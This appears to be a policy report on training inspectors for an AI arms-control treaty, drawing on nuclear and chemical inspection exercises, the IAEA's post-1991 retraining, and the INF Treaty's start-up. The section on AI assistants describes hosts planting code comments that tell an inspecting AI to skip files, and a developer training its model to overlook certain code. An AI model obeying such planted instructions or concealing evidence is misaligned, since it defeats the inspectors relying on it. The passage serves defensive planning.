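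Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, described the exercise in an interview with Коммерсантъ, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The planners placed physical evidence in the desert but used no nuclear material. Separate groups played the inspectors, the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. Russian experts also took part, so an exercise can apparently still bring rivals together even when the treaty it supports has not entered into force.

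The evaluators' findings will probably take a while. After the exercise in Jordan, the organisation planned two workshops and about a year of analysis. The gaps between exercises are six years and then twelve, so many inspectors will take part in only one. The organisation runs smaller exercises in between, and Walker mentions three in the two years before Jordan.

Even a very large exercise is easier than a real inspection in some respects. A conference poster, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), calls the artificiality of exercises unavoidable and notes that planners have plenty of time to choose the location. Real inspectors would have to reach the country within six days of the decision to inspect. An AI inspectorate could easily imitate this time pressure by giving trainees the name of the site and the declaration only a day or two before they arrive.

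### Managed access at a pretend weapons laboratory

A data centre is a closed building that holds many secrets, so the closest precedent for AI verification is a series of British and Norwegian exercises on dismantling nuclear warheads. The exercises tested managed access, which lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact while the host protects unrelated secrets.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise in which the fictional "Kingdom of Torland", which had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, invited the "Republic of Luvania" to verify the dismantling of one. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played Torland, and the United Kingdom, which has them, played the inspectors. Reversing their real roles lowered the risk of revealing real weapon designs and gave each side experience of the other's position. The exercise used a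 mock laboratory in Norway and a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt. The inspectors first visited in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through several days of dismantling.

Torland's staff searched the inspectors, took their phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment and collected their numbered notepads at the door. Inspectors could not see the radiation readings from the bomb, so a jointly designed device compared the readings with the declaration and showed a green or red light. For everything else, the inspectors used seals marked with glitter, photographs, radiation sweeps and a limited set of documents.

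Many of the problems were mundane. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland had too few staff to escort inspectors and help with technical work at the same time. When inspectors outnumbered the staff, some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors later thought they had rushed to put seals on everything and should first have considered how someone might remove material. Relations became friendlier as the days passed, which built trust but could have made the inspectors less careful.

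At the end, both teams had high confidence in the result, but the report acknowledges "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures, and several points at which the host might have diverted material. The inspectors also could not prove that the object was a bomb, and could only follow whatever Torland had given them. An inspector under an AI treaty would have the same problem, because carefully following the copies of a model doesn't show that the host originally presented the model it had declared.

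*The United Kingdom* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012) describes a less friendly version that the two countries tried in December 2010. They swapped roles and moved to a low-security building at one of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment sites. The planners told the hosts to put security first, to wait for requests instead of offering help, and to act as if they had never hosted an inspection. Torland allowed four inspectors at a time into the storage building, for 75 minutes. The two sides had never agreed on what "the facility" meant. The inspectors thought it was the room with the container, but Torland counted the whole building, so the time the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing came out of the 75 minutes.

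They did get in and see the container, but they could not work out how someone might smuggle material out of the building, and they left with little confidence in their findings. The report concludes that a cooperative host can increase confidence. That is plausible, though the 2010 inspectors also had a different task, a shorter visit and a different building.

The larger weakness is that neither exercise appears to have included any cheating. Torland was honest in both, so the inspectors who felt confident in 2009 were right, and the doubts raised in 2010 were misplaced. If Torland had secretly removed something in 2009, friendly hosts might have left the inspectors just as confident, but wrong. A school for AI inspectors should record trainees' confidence and compare it with what the host actually did.

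Britain ran a similar exercise with the United States in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) reports that the two fictional states negotiated which instruments to use and then how to use them. They ran into trouble over checking the instruments for tampering. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the hosts expected an equal part in those checks because a mistake could make them look guilty. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling, and the hosts began to doubt the monitors' sincerity when they refused to answer. A host and an inspector who both want to examine the same network tap could easily have this argument, and it would be better to have it first in an exercise.

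### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

Exercises can also help governments agree on a method of verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but had still not ratified it in the 1980s, partly because they disagreed on how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, an on-site system. The physicist Lamb explains that a larger explosion's shock wave initially expands faster, so its speed gives an estimate of the explosion's size.

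The two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists together measured a real nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. On the day of the second test, the United States said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. The US government had been arguing for CORRTEX, so its assessment was not neutral, and Lamb describes such methods as more intrusive than seismic ones.

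The US Senate unanimously consented to the treaty's ratification on 25 September 1990, after the two sides had negotiated long verification protocols, according to van der Vink and Paine. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The general thaw in relations must have helped too. Two Soviet participants thought the personal contact had mattered most, and one of them, Viktor Mikhailov, ranked it above the technical results.

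The experiment tested instruments and access arrangements under good conditions, since both sides knew the time and place of each explosion and neither was trying to hide one. It could show that foreign scientists could bring equipment onto a nuclear test site and measure an explosion, but not that they would detect cheating.

The United States and China could do something similar with AI. Each could run the same agreed training job in its own data centre while specialists from both countries measured it with the same instruments. If they used published code and a small model, neither would have to reveal anything valuable. The exercise would show whether the two teams read the same data the same way, and would force both governments to settle matters like customs clearance for instruments and who may touch a server. It would be a good first exercise for two countries that don't yet trust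 each other enough to allow searches for violations.

### Mock inspections at chemical plants

The OPCW uses working factories for mock inspections, as it did in 2026 during a three-day course in Kuala Lumpur run with the Malaysian government. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* (2026) reports that 33 people from 11 countries took part. Most were regulators and industry representatives, who normally receive inspectors. In the exercise they played the inspectors, reviewing declarations and dealing with the plant's staff.

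A working plant provides details that would be hard to invent for a mock site, such as employees with other work to do. But its managers can't let visitors disrupt production, and planting a convincing violation there would be difficult. Participants in the Malaysian exercise seem to have practised the routine of an inspection without being tested on whether they could detect cheating. That was reasonable, since their job is to prepare honest declarations and host visits, but inspectors would need to practise both.

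### What exists for AI

Nobody has yet run an equivalent exercise for AI inspectors, as far as the public record shows. The closest thing is Lucid Computing's test site, where the red team controls the test plan, according to Amodo. That is the right arrangement, because a company that sells verification technology shouldn't choose how its own products are tested. But the red team doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so the site is so far evidence only that such tests can be organised.

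Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* also offers outside researchers free use of a cage in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. It describes one cabinet, with no guarantee of accelerators and none of the fast networks that large training runs use. The cage may be separate from the red team's test site, or an earlier stage of it. Lucid recommends it for practising physical audits and learning about cable routes, access controls and maintenance windows, but warns that it can't reproduce the behaviour of a large cluster. An AI school could use it soon for a day of practice in a real building. But users must agree to publish what they learn, so it would be a poor place for exercises that reveal how often inspectors fail.

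In an earlier proposal for trial inspections, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes. The agency would start with shared safety tests and remote monitoring, and try out data-centre inspections last, only at the largest clusters. Inspectors might check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring devices, which would limit what they learned about a company's work. Belfield takes confidentiality seriously because the American pharmaceutical industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

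Belfield calls inspections a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Real inspections may well take that long, but exercises can start sooner. The CTBTO has held three for a treaty that isn't in force, and Britain and Norway invented a treaty for theirs. Two friendly governments could run one with a borrowed server rack and a fictional agreement, and would find out which parts of his proposal companies object to.

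### A specification for a mock AI facility

A useful mock facility could be fairly small. The following design would suit a team of six inspectors, but no one has built or tested it.

Twelve racks would hold 48 servers, each declared to contain eight accelerators. Four would work, and the others could be retired or broken machines with the correct boards and labels, which inspectors can count and identify just as well. If a working server costs $300,000, four would cost $1.2 million, compared with $14.4 million for all 48. Cheap ordinary servers could supply the noise and heat.

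The working servers in a mock facility need a fast network, a separate network for administrators and one connection to the outside, with places to attach taps. The building should have a loading bay, a power room, a store for spare parts and at least one room that the treaty doesn't cover, so that the host has something to protect. Inspectors also need an office outside the secure area, which the British and Norwegian teams found very important because the inspectors could use their own computers there and argue in private.

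The records will probably take longer to prepare than the hall. The team should receive about three months of job logs, repair orders, delivery notes, electricity readings, door records and staff rotas. The control team could write one master history of the site and generate every record from it, so that the records agree unless someone changes them on purpose. The control team should then add ordinary clerical errors. During the visit, the working servers should actually run the jobs listed for those days.

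An exercise with six inspectors needs about ten people to play the hosts: six escorts, two technicians, a site manager and a government official who knows the treaty. With fewer, escorts would double as technicians, as they did in Norway. Real data-centre staff should play some of these parts, since they know which requests are unreasonable and would learn to host an inspection.

A control team of four or five people should write the scenario, plant the evidence and decide what happens when a player does something unexpected. They should not work for the school, the host or any company whose equipment is on trial. Before the exercise, they could write down the correct answer and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, so that nobody can quietly change it later. A different group should evaluate the inspectors' conduct without knowing the answer, because evaluators who knew it might give a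 careless team good marks for happening to be right. The Jordan exercise had separate teams for the inspectors, the host, the controllers, the evaluators and the managers, and used colour-coded clothing or badges to keep them apart.

A full exercise could take four days. The inspectors would spend the first day negotiating access, agreeing on definitions and settling when the inspection's time limit starts. They would spend the next two days on site and the last day writing a report, to which the host could respond. The control team should interrupt the exercise at least once, for example with a failed server that the host wants to replace immediately, and should give the host an explanation to offer for everything suspicious.

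Exercises should also allow inspectors to fail by collecting too much information, because taking the host's secrets home damages the treaty even if the inspectors detect a violation. The control team could leave an invented customer file or chip design where a careless inspector might photograph it, then search the inspectors' cameras and notes.

### Hall, borrowed data centre or simulation?

| | Purpose-built hall | Borrowed data centre | Simulation |
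|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few million dollars to set up, then mostly staff | Low set-up cost, but the owner loses working time | Low once someone has written the software and records |
| Realism | Good for people, objects and access; poor for scale | Best for scale, routines and staff | Good for records and decisions; poor for physical checks |
| Secrecy | No real secrets to lose; the school controls who learns the scenarios | The owner's secrets need protection, and the owner sees the inspectors' methods | No host secrets, but someone could copy every scenario at once |
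| Best use | Repeated tests with planted violations | A final rehearsal shortly before real inspections | Many short drills in analysis and negotiation |

The cost of borrowing a real site depends mainly on whether its accelerators can keep working during the exercise. If the owner has to stop 1,024 of them for three days and could have rented each out for $2 an hour, the lost income is about $147,000. That is affordable once a year but not once a week. Inspectors could reduce the loss by using only a few racks, but they would then lose much of the scale that makes a real site worth borrowing.

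A simulation could be as simple as a set of records and photographs, with a colleague playing the site manager over video. It can test whether a team asks for the right documents and reaches a sensible conclusion, and several teams can work on the same case at once. It can't expose practical problems with equipment, such as seals that peel off paint.

A school with little money should start with simulations and one borrowed rack, then build a mock hall once it has regular classes. The hall is the best long-term investment of the three because the control team can freely plant violations in it and reset it for the next group.

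### Planting violations and honest mistakes

Each exercise should either contain a violation or be completely compliant, and the inspectors shouldn't know which. The table lists types of violation, each with an innocent problem that could raise similar suspicions. The details of each scenario belong in the restricted part of the school's training.

| Planted violation | Similar problem at a compliant site |
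|---|---|
| Accelerators missing from the declaration | Spare servers that arrived after the declaration date |
| Declared accelerators that are not there | Servers away for repair, with paperwork |
| A forbidden training run | A permitted job under the wrong name |
| False records | A wrongly set clock or a copying error |
| Interference with a seal or sensor | Damage during ordinary maintenance |
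| Refusal of access that the treaty guarantees | A genuine safety closure |

The control team should decide at random, for instance by tossing a coin, whether the site is compliant or in violation. If it alternated the two, or nearly always planted a violation, trainees would soon guess what to expect. The team should choose the host's manner separately. The 2010 British hosts were obstructive but honest, and a real cheat might be charming. If hosts in exercises are rude only when they are cheating, inspectors will learn to treat rudeness as evidence of cheating.

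False accusations matter because most inspected sites will probably comply with the treaty. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, of which 50 are in violation. If they detect 90% of the violations and wrongly accuse 10% of the compliant sites, they will make 45 correct accusations and 95 false ones. With about two-thirds of accusations false, governments would soon start ignoring them. If a second team with the same error rates checked every accusation independently, about 40 correct and 10 false ones would remain. Exercises should therefore include a follow-up inspection, in which a second team investigates the first team's suspicions and reaches its own conclusions.

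### How many trials make a score?

Suppose an inspectorate wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a team detects at least 90% of violations. The usual approach is to ask how easily a team that isn't good enough could pass by luck. A team that detects exactly 90% would succeed in 29 trials out of 29 with probability

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

That is below 5%, so 29 straight successes are enough. After 28, the chance would still be 5.2%. If the inspectorate wants to allow one miss, it needs 46 trials:

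0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 4.8%

The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one.

The school has to choose one of these tests before it starts. If it plans 29 trials but extends the test to 46 whenever a team misses once, the 90% team gets a second chance to pass and does so about 7% of the time overall.

Both tests are hard on good teams, as the chances of passing show:

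| Share of violations the team really detects | 29 trials, no misses | 46 trials, at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

A team that detects 95% of violations meets the standard but would usually fail the test. Failing means only that the team hasn't proved its ability in the trials. A longer test is fairer if the school has the resources to run it.

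The school also has to define success in advance. A reasonable rule is that the team's report must specifically identify the planted violation, cite evidence for it and arrive on time. If the inspectors ask for more evidence, as they often should, the control team could grant one follow-up visit or one set of extra records and then require a conclusion.

The inspectorate must count trials at compliant sites separately. If a team makes no false accusations in 29 of them, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that the team's true rate of false accusations is below 10%. This brings the total to 58 trials, which would take 29 working days as half-day drills, two a day, but 232 as four-day exercises, more than any team could spare. The school should therefore measure detection with short drills and use the longer exercises to practise everything the drills leave out.

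The calculation assumes independent trials, but that assumption is easy to break. A team that returns to the same hall 58 times will learn where everything is. Former trainees may describe the scenarios to their friends. If all 29 violations involve missing servers, the score doesn't measure how well the team detects forbidden training runs. To make the 90% claim for each of the six types of violation, a team would need 174 successful trials, so an inspectorate would have to decide which types matter most.

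Another option is to test the school as a whole. If 29 different teams each face one new violation and all detect it, the result supports a claim about the typical team from that school. This demands less of each team, but one weak team among many strong ones could easily go unnoticed.

A single exercise gives very weak evidence of how good a team is. If a team succeeds in its only trial, the inspectorate can conclude with 95% confidence only that it detects more than 5% of violations. Ten successes out of ten raise that figure to about 74%. The $20 million exercise in Jordan counts as only one trial, and its planners had chosen the scenario carefully. Large exercises are still worth holding because one failure can be enough to expose a fault, as when the Jordan exercise showed that inspectors should test their cameras before they leave Vienna.

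## Retraining inspectors when the technology or the rules change

Inspectors who are tested only on what states have declared can pass every test and still look in the wrong place. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light. Part of the programme had been running in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, near reactors that the agency already inspected.

### What inspectors had not learned to look for

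*Knowledge Acquisition Skills Training for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Inspections* (Morris and Toquam, 1993) describes the earlier system as mainly an audit. An inspector could audit a plant correctly without asking what an unlisted building was for. There had been some tendency to treat inspectors as careful data collectors and leave the conclusions to their supervisors.

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, so called because the agency expected it to take two years. Better training was one of its seven tasks. For this task, Morris and Toquam compared 17 courses, manuals and tests from other organisations, written for investigators such as environmental inspectors, accident investigators, fraud examiners and private detectives. Fifteen covered interviewing, but only four covered how a team should pool its ideas during an investigation.

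They recommended that inspectors work out before each visit what it would take to fool them, and vary their routine so that a plant's staff can't prepare for it. Someone should debrief the inspectors afterwards, because even thorough notes leave things out. One of the tests they found, from 1948, would suit AI inspectors. The candidate interviews a person who has rehearsed the answers and volunteers almost nothing, but drops an important hint once or twice. The examiners score whether the candidate follows it up.

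### The courses that followed

By 2001 the IAEA had a full set of new courses, which the IAEA Bulletin describes. Inspectors began with a week-long seminar on the new system, where they could question its designers.

Inspectors then learned environmental sampling. Nuclear work leaves tiny particles on nearby surfaces, and a laboratory can often identify the work from them. Inspectors practised planning where to wipe, taking the samples and handling them properly. According to *Training in Tbilisi nuclear facility provides new sampling perspectives for IAEA inspectors*, they have also trained at a nuclear site in Georgia.

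A course on proliferation indicators covered the equipment and building features that suggest undeclared nuclear work. *Basic visual observation skills training course* describes a 16-hour version of the accompanying observation course, which inspectors took in Vienna in February and May 1995. Twelve hours covered perception, attention, memory, mental mapping and judgement, and the course ended with a simulated inspection. In *Training in Enhanced Observational Skills for International Safeguards Inspectors*, Morris lists the course's first aim as changing inspectors' attitude so that they become more inquisitive.

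Other courses introduced satellite images and taught inspectors to evaluate a whole country. In a four-day workshop, staff learned to combine a state's declarations with inspection results and public information in one report. Inspectors also trained for "complementary access", the wider visits that the Additional Protocol allows. *IAEA Additional Protocol Complementary Access Pilot Course* (Boyer, 2006) describes 12 inspectors and five instructors practising such visits in the United States, in a scenario with invented countries.

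### Weak evidence that the courses worked

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of inspectors' performance before and after these courses. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the IAEA had no system for measuring how well its new safeguards detected undeclared activities. The agency counted its inspections and the declared material it had accounted for, but these counts could not show how much undeclared activity it missed. In 2004, a group of experts appointed by the IAEA's Director General called the agency's ability to detect such activity largely untested.

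American and IAEA officials credited the new system with revealing undeclared activities in South Korea, Egypt and Iran, but these cases are weak evidence about training. South Korea reported its own experiments while preparing a declaration under the Additional Protocol. In Egypt, the IAEA followed up on material that current and former Egyptian nuclear officials had published. In Iran, inspectors gained wider access after the government agreed in late 2003 to act as if the protocol were in force. New legal rights and careful reading at headquarters probably mattered at least as much as better observation on site.

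The evidence for environmental sampling itself is better. In the early 1990s, samples from North Korea's declared facilities suggested that it had separated plutonium later, and in much larger quantities, than it had reported. Inspectors took these samples before the new curriculum existed, so the case supports the method more than the teaching.

A school for AI inspectors could test a course by picking 12 of 24 inspectors at random, teaching them to look for undeclared equipment, and then sending all 24 separately through a mock hall with a concealed room. Suppose ten of the trained inspectors find the room and only four of the others do. If the course made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur only about 2% of the time. The other 12 could take the course afterwards.

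### Teaching AI inspectors to find what is missing

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two jobs. Verifiers have to account for how known data centres use their chips and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The table proposes a way to adapt the IAEA's courses to both jobs, which no inspectorate has tried.

| IAEA course | AI counterpart | Closing exercise |
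|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Traces of past work: leftover files, repair records, lists of machines in network switches | Find evidence of a server that the host removed yesterday |
| Proliferation indicators | Signs of extra computing: power feeds, cooling, spare parts, fast network cables | Pick out the one suspicious site among ten ordinary ones |
| Observation skills | Noticing and remembering changes in a repetitive building | Walk a hall twice and list what changed |
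| Satellite imagery | Recognising large data centres and estimating their power supply | Estimate a known site's size and state the margin of error |
| State evaluation | Accounting for a whole country's chips | Assess a fictional country with a known answer |
| Complementary access | Short-notice visits to places outside the declaration | Visit a university cluster with one day's notice |

Inspectors could look for unreported training at a declared site by adding up accelerator-hours. A site with 1,024 accelerators has 737,280 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the declared jobs, repairs and idle time add up to only 600,000. If H100s spent the missing 137,280 hours training at half their peak speed, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 25 times the level at which the draft superintelligence treaty would require approval. Trainees should follow up this gap, like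 any other discrepancy, before they report a violation.

Accounting for a country's chips works in a similar way. Suppose trade records show that 120,000 accelerators entered a country and 8,000 left, and inspectors saw 5,000 destroyed. The country should have 107,000, but it declares 101,000. If the import figure could be wrong by 5%, that error alone could explain the gap of 6,000. Analysts need to recognise when a gap like this is too uncertain to support an accusation but large enough to justify more questions.

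The IAEA also lists the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that shorter routes and more sensitive materials receive more checks, and uses "near term" to mean two years or less. AI analysts could rank routes such as smuggling chips, renting them abroad or misusing declared ones, but they would have to estimate the time each takes in weeks and months.

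Satellite images would help mainly with large sites. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 of them use 140 megawatts, and analysts might see the substation and rows of cooling equipment. A thousand use only 1.4 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory might use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

Short-notice visits need a different plan as well. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors must usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for buildings on a site where they are already working. A host can stop a training run and delete its files within minutes, but would struggle to remove a thousand servers in a day without leaving marks, cables and delivery records. Trainees should therefore look first for hardware and for signs that someone has moved it.

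### Why AI skills go out of date sooner

Nuclear inspectors also have to keep up with new technology. The IAEA is replacing several of its seals and cameras, and Marc Ruch of Los Alamos told Summerscales that instructors must develop training for new reactor fuels before the fuels reach real facilities. But uranium-235 still emits the same gamma rays as it did in 1973, when Los Alamos first taught its basic course. The textbook that grew out of the courses has been a standard reference since 1991, and its second edition came out in 2024.

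AI accelerators change about every two years. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The Blackwell generation began shipping around the end of 2024, and Nvidia planned its successor, Rubin, for 2026. Each generation can spoil a rule that inspectors have learned:

- **Counting.** Many H100 servers hold eight accelerators. One common Blackwell rack holds 72, in 18 trays of four, and each accelerator combines two large chips in one package. A declaration has to specify what counts as one.
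- **Treaty limits.** A B200, one of the Blackwell models, performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. Two full servers of H100s only just reach the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, but one full server of B200s exceeds it.
- **Electricity.** A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. At full load, 1,024 B200s use about 172 megawatt-hours a week. An inspector who still assumed 700 watts would think that about 440 undeclared accelerators were running.

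The methods used to train AI models change too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning. In this method a model generates many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. An inspector who last trained in 2023 could mistake much of such a run for inference.

Developers have also found ways to train with less communication. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. If a full exchange is 20 gigabytes and happens every 500 steps, the average is 40 megabytes a step. A network link too slow for ordinary training might therefore be fast enough for DiLoCo.

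The school could certify inspectors for three years in interviewing, treaty law, sampling and seal examination, but for only one year in skills tied to particular chips or software.

### What should trigger retraining

Fixed expiry dates are too slow for a sudden change, so certain events should require retraining as soon as they happen.

| Event | Who retrains | Test before they resume the task |
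|---|---|---|
| A new accelerator or server design | People who count, install sensors or measure | Identify it in a mixed rack and take a reading with a new baseline |
| A new training method | People who read logs and code or recompute work | Find a concealed run that uses it |
| A change in the treaty | Everyone | Deal with a host who quotes the old rule |
| A failed exercise | The team, once instructors know why it failed | A new scenario with the same kind of violation |
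| A newly found evasion | Everyone certified in the method it defeats | Sort altered items from intact ones |
| A year away from field work | The individual | The practical tests and one supervised visit |

New hardware is the easiest change to plan for. The treaty could require a party to notify the inspectorate, say, 90 days before it installs a new type of accelerator in large numbers, and to lend the school a few units. Instructors could then prepare the lesson before inspectors encountered the hardware on site.

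When a team fails an exercise, instructors should give the same scenario to two or three other teams before blaming the first. If the others also fail, the course or the method probably needs to change. An inspector who fails one test should lose only the certificate for that test. If a single failure could end a career, inspectors would have a strong reason to hide their doubts.

A newly found evasion also casts doubt on past inspections. Suppose inspectors discover that a host has used convincing forged labels, and that the same forgery could have fooled them at 40 other sites. Retraining would protect future visits, but the inspectorate would also have to re-examine the old photographs and perhaps return to some of the sites. It should keep the reason for the retraining secret until those checks are finished, because an announcement would reveal to other cheating hosts which trick had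 worked. It could do this by including the lesson in an ordinary refresher course.

The IAEA introduced a formal qualification process for inspectors in 2005, and GAO reported that inspectors needed further training after qualifying to maintain their skills. A former inspector told GAO that all in-house training was in English, which made it hard for some colleagues to absorb. Requalification should rely mainly on practical tests, because a written exam could measure an inspector's English instead of their skills.

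### AI assistants in inspection work

Inspectors could hand part of the checking to AI. The IAEA already has a chatbot that runs offline on its own premises, mainly to speed up administrative work. It also has software that reviews surveillance images, which it has authorised at seven facilities in Canada. The IAEA says this software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on the images. An AI inspectorate would also need to know how often such software misses something.

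Current AI systems can do much of the reading in a data-centre inspection. They can go through months of job logs, match jobs to code, compare both with electricity records and list the contradictions. They can explain what a large program does and write small tests to check the explanation. This would help most with training code, which few inspectors can read quickly.

Inspectors still have to check the results. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 job records, of which 20 are false. If it flags 95% of the false records and 1% of the honest ones, inspectors will receive about 1,019 flagged records, of which 19 are false. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one inspector about a month, but without the assistant, the inspector would have to read all 100,000.

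False records that the assistant misses are harder to find. If inspectors read 300 unflagged records and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest could still be false, which is about 990 records. A better check is to insert known false records into the inspectors' own copy. If inspectors insert 59 and the assistant finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of false records of that kind.

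A host could also plant instructions for the assistant, such as a code comment telling it to skip the next file. AI models sometimes follow instructions they find in material they are supposed to examine. The school should put such comments in its practice records.

Inspectors must be able, without the assistant's help, to draw the random sample, confirm that the files match the fingerprints the host gave earlier, and trace every finding to the original record before it goes into a report. They also have to examine the hardware and question the staff themselves. Once a year, each inspector should audit a small set of records by hand to keep the skill and to have results to compare with the assistant's.

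Teaching this would take time even at an experienced inspectorate. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists staff understanding of information technology, including AI, among its 17 top priorities for outside support.

### When the assistant comes from an inspected company

A treaty would cover the companies that make the strongest models. If an inspectorate used one of their models over the internet, the company might see the questions and learn what inspectors suspected. Running the model offline, as the IAEA does, would solve that problem, but the developer could still have trained it to overlook certain code.

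METR accepted a similar risk when it used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. A treaty inspectorate should not rely solely on a company's model to review that company's records. It could run two assistants from rival developers, ideally one American and one Chinese, and have a person examine anything either flags. If each misses 5% of false records and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% will get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, since both may miss the same well-disguised records.

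The inspectorate should also keep the exact version it has tested. A developer's update may improve the assistant, but the inspectorate should treat it as new equipment and repeat the tests with planted records.

### Experience that leaves with the staff

Retraining inspectors helps an agency only while they stay. GAO found that 38 of the IAEA's 75 senior inspectors and safeguards managers in 2005 were due to retire within five years, including several inspectors with expertise in uranium enrichment. The IAEA also refused to hire an expert in environmental samples because he was 62, its retirement age. The United States instead paid him to work for the IAEA as a part-time consultant, at a higher cost.

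The IAEA often began hiring only after a post was empty and needed six months on average to fill it, so the person who knew the job had left before the replacement arrived. New staff then took one to two years to become fully capable.

The OPCW is a non-career organisation that normally limits staff to seven years. This limit brings in new people and makes it harder for anyone to become too comfortable with the hosts, but it also removes inspectors who are still good at the job. Shorter contracts make the problem worse, because an inspector who needs two years to become fully capable and leaves after three works at full capability for only one year.

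Staff turnover would do less harm to an AI inspectorate's knowledge of chips than to its knowledge of particular sites, such as which manager delays visits and which explanation has changed since last year. New recruits would often know the latest chips better than the people they replaced. An inspectorate could therefore hire chip and machine learning specialists for about three years, and offer longer contracts to team leaders, investigators and instructors.

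Good records can preserve some of this experience. Each site should have a file that includes unresolved suspicions as well as findings, and departing inspectors should go through it with their successors. Training records should list the version of each course a person took, so that when someone discovers a new evasion, the inspectorate can see who learned the method it defeats.

Instructors are harder to replace. Officials at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which manages American technical support for safeguards, told GAO that many of the IAEA's best instructors were leaving. Many instructors were also full-time inspectors, and their growing workload left them less time to teach. A former inspector said the agency had no good system for mentoring newcomers in the field, though by 2016 it was giving each new inspector a mentor. The teaching load is large. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA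 gave 47 different staff courses a total of 78 times, including 34 times outside Vienna.

An AI inspectorate should have some full-time instructors and send them on inspections for a few weeks each year to keep their lessons current. It should also hire replacements before inspectors leave. A three-month overlap would let the new inspector visit the most difficult sites with someone who already knows them, and would cost about $20,000 to $33,000 per post, based on the earlier salary estimates.

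## How early to start and how many to train each year

A new inspectorate has to fill every post at once, often before anyone knows when inspections will begin, while an established one can hire one replacement at a time. Governments have built inspection workforces under these conditions for the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN's return to Iraq.

### Five and a half months to prepare for the INF Treaty

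Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history (Harahan 1993), describes a ten-person military task force that had started planning about a week before the signing, with no money or staff for a new inspection agency. On 15 January 1988, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA). Its first 42 people moved into a vacant office in Washington on 8 February, when some experts thought inspections could begin as early as May.

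By mid-March OSIA had chosen 200 inspectors, enough for 20 teams of ten. They came mostly from the armed forces. Some had been military attachés in Moscow, others had served in missile units or as Russian linguists, and a few had helped negotiate the treaty. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the agency's director, had no time to develop a full training programme, so he relied on the judgement of team leaders he picked himself, most of whom had at least 15 years of service. Most of the new staff then took an introductory course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials.

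OSIA teams learned more from rehearsals. From 7 April they carried out mock inspections of the 31 American sites that Soviet inspectors would be allowed to visit. They spoke Russian, used the site diagrams from the treaty and usually inspected each site twice. Two senior officers wanted to postpone the exercise because several team leaders were unavailable, but Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. He later called these inspections the most useful training the agency had done. Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections began.

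American and Soviet officials were still settling the procedures while the teams practised. In three rounds of talks between March and May, the officials resolved more than a hundred practical questions, including what measuring equipment inspectors could bring.

In June Lajoie told reporters that OSIA was "about as ready as we could expect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. Inspections began on 1 July, 168 days after Reagan's order, and the Americans completed 133 in the first 60 days. This shows that the teams could do the work on time, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a determined cheat.

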